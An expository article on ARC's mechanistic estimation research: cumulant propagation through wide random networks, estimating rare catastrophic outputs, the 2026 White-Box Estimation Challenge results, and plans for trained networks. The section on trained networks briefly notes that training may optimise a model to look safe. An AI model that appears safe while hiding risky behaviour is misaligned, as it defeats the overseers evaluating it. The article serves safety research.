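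The method is a deduction–projection estimator that tracks joint cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer. Multiplying by the weights only requires the rule for sums. ReLU is neither a sum nor a product, so the method approximates it with the polynomial that has the smallest squared error for a Gaussian input with the estimated mean and variance.

The discarded terms are small when the network is wide. In a network of width n, each neuron's input is a sum of n terms with unrelated random weights, so it is nearly Gaussian, and the inputs to two neurons have a covariance of only about 1/√n, or about 1/16 at width 256. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance of two neurons' outputs is a series in powers of the covariance of their inputs, so we can cut the series off early with little error.

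This fails when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, because a neuron's variance is about 1 at any width and its powers don't shrink as the width grows. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants with repeated neurons by expanding powers of the activation function directly. When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances, which they need because the average output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

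With the adjustments, the mean squared error is at most of order 1/n^K for a fixed number of layers. Storing the highest-order cumulants in factorised form cuts the running time by a further factor of about n when K is 3 or more. Wu and colleagues prove that for polynomial activation functions, this version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes n times longer, of order n²/ε².

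In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. They don't know how to match sampling as L grows without limit, or for a narrow network as the required accuracy keeps increasing.

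These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms often lose to sampling, partly because ARC has not optimised the code.

### Rare events and the guess of zero

A small mean squared error means little for a very rare event. If an event has probability p, always guessing 0 gives a squared error of p², while averaging N samples gives a mean squared error of about p/N. Guessing 0 has the lower error whenever p is below 1/N. In the example with three conditions, p is 10⁻¹⁸. A million samples give a mean squared error of about 10⁻²⁴, while guessing 0 gives 10⁻³⁶. An estimator could match sampling's error here without containing any information about how a catastrophe might happen.

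The matching sampling principle excludes this guess only because it covers every ε, including values that correspond to more than 10¹⁸ samples. With any realistic amount of compute, matching the sampler's squared error isn't enough to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, so Wu and colleagues also measured relative error. In a network with four hidden layers, they replaced the last ReLU layer with a test of whether each value exceeds 3, then used cumulants up to third order to estimate how often this happens. This took about as much compute as 5,695 samples, and that many samples would do worse than guessing 0 for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The cumulant method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat guessing 0 and the other methods they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

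Better estimates of rare events could also change how developers train models. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so the training may do nothing to prevent it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could lower the disaster's probability even if no sample contains the disaster. Wu and colleagues have tried this only on a small scale, with a network of width 8 trained to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

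### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its methods break down as depth grows, but said that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Entrants could use any method, and ARC encouraged them to use language models.

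An entry receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, an entry's score on each network is its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it uses, or by 1/2 if it uses less than half. Lower scores are better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

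The first phase opened in June with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the methods that participants described. Many of the better ones ran the network on a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly over all directions. One such entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored about four times better than plain sampling.

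| Method | Public score in the first phase |
|---|---|
| Improved cumulant propagation (Team Puffi) | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread inputs with a cumulant correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Team Puffi's cumulant method had 77% less error at the last layer than the factorised third-order algorithm, but it still did worse than plain sampling. Cumulants were more useful in the team's other entry. That entry estimated cumulants up to the ninth layer, where they are still fairly accurate, and used them to correct the average from the evenly spread inputs. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the error by about 18%.

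The organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling, and the change was meant to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that weighted covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%, and scored about 25% better than its baseline.

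The second phase closed on 17 October. It offered $100,000 in prizes, on top of the first phase's $50,000. The final ranking depends on new networks that entrants have not seen, and the organisers do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. The public results show that mechanistic estimates can improve on sampling in deep random networks as part of a combined method, but they do not yet show that these estimates can replace sampling.

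### Trained networks and advice

ARC's larger goal is to handle trained networks, whose weights are not independent random numbers. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update the estimator's advice after each training step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, so the advice would have to specify which ones to track.

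Advice is useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the matching sampling principle, in which an explaining algorithm observes the training process and produces the advice in at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify even doubling the cost of training.

ARC hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it, instead of analysing the finished network. The reason is that obfuscation could hide the structure from any practical estimator that had only the weights, as in the earlier example of the altered SHA-256 circuit. Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide any program's structure this thoroughly.

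ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression that describes the weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. An estimator for random networks might then work on the compressed description. But ARC doubts that the simplest version of this works, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its weights. The useful structure could then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

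A further difficulty is that no one has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC accepts learning about the inputs from samples because training may have optimised the model to look safe, but nothing has optimised the world in this way. This can still be more accurate than plain sampling. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0, and we want to estimate the average of ReLU(x) from T samples. Averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of about 0.34/T. Using the samples only to estimate the input mean, then calculating the average of ReLU for a Gaussian with that mean, gives about 0.25/T.

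The evidence for trained networks is much weaker than for random ones. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The low-order cumulants of these networks may not be the largest, so ARC uses the advice to store coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. It had not yet found an efficient way to sum the series that gives the cumulants from those coefficients. In 2026, ARC said that it did not fully understand any nontrivial problem that requires an estimator to use advice about structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
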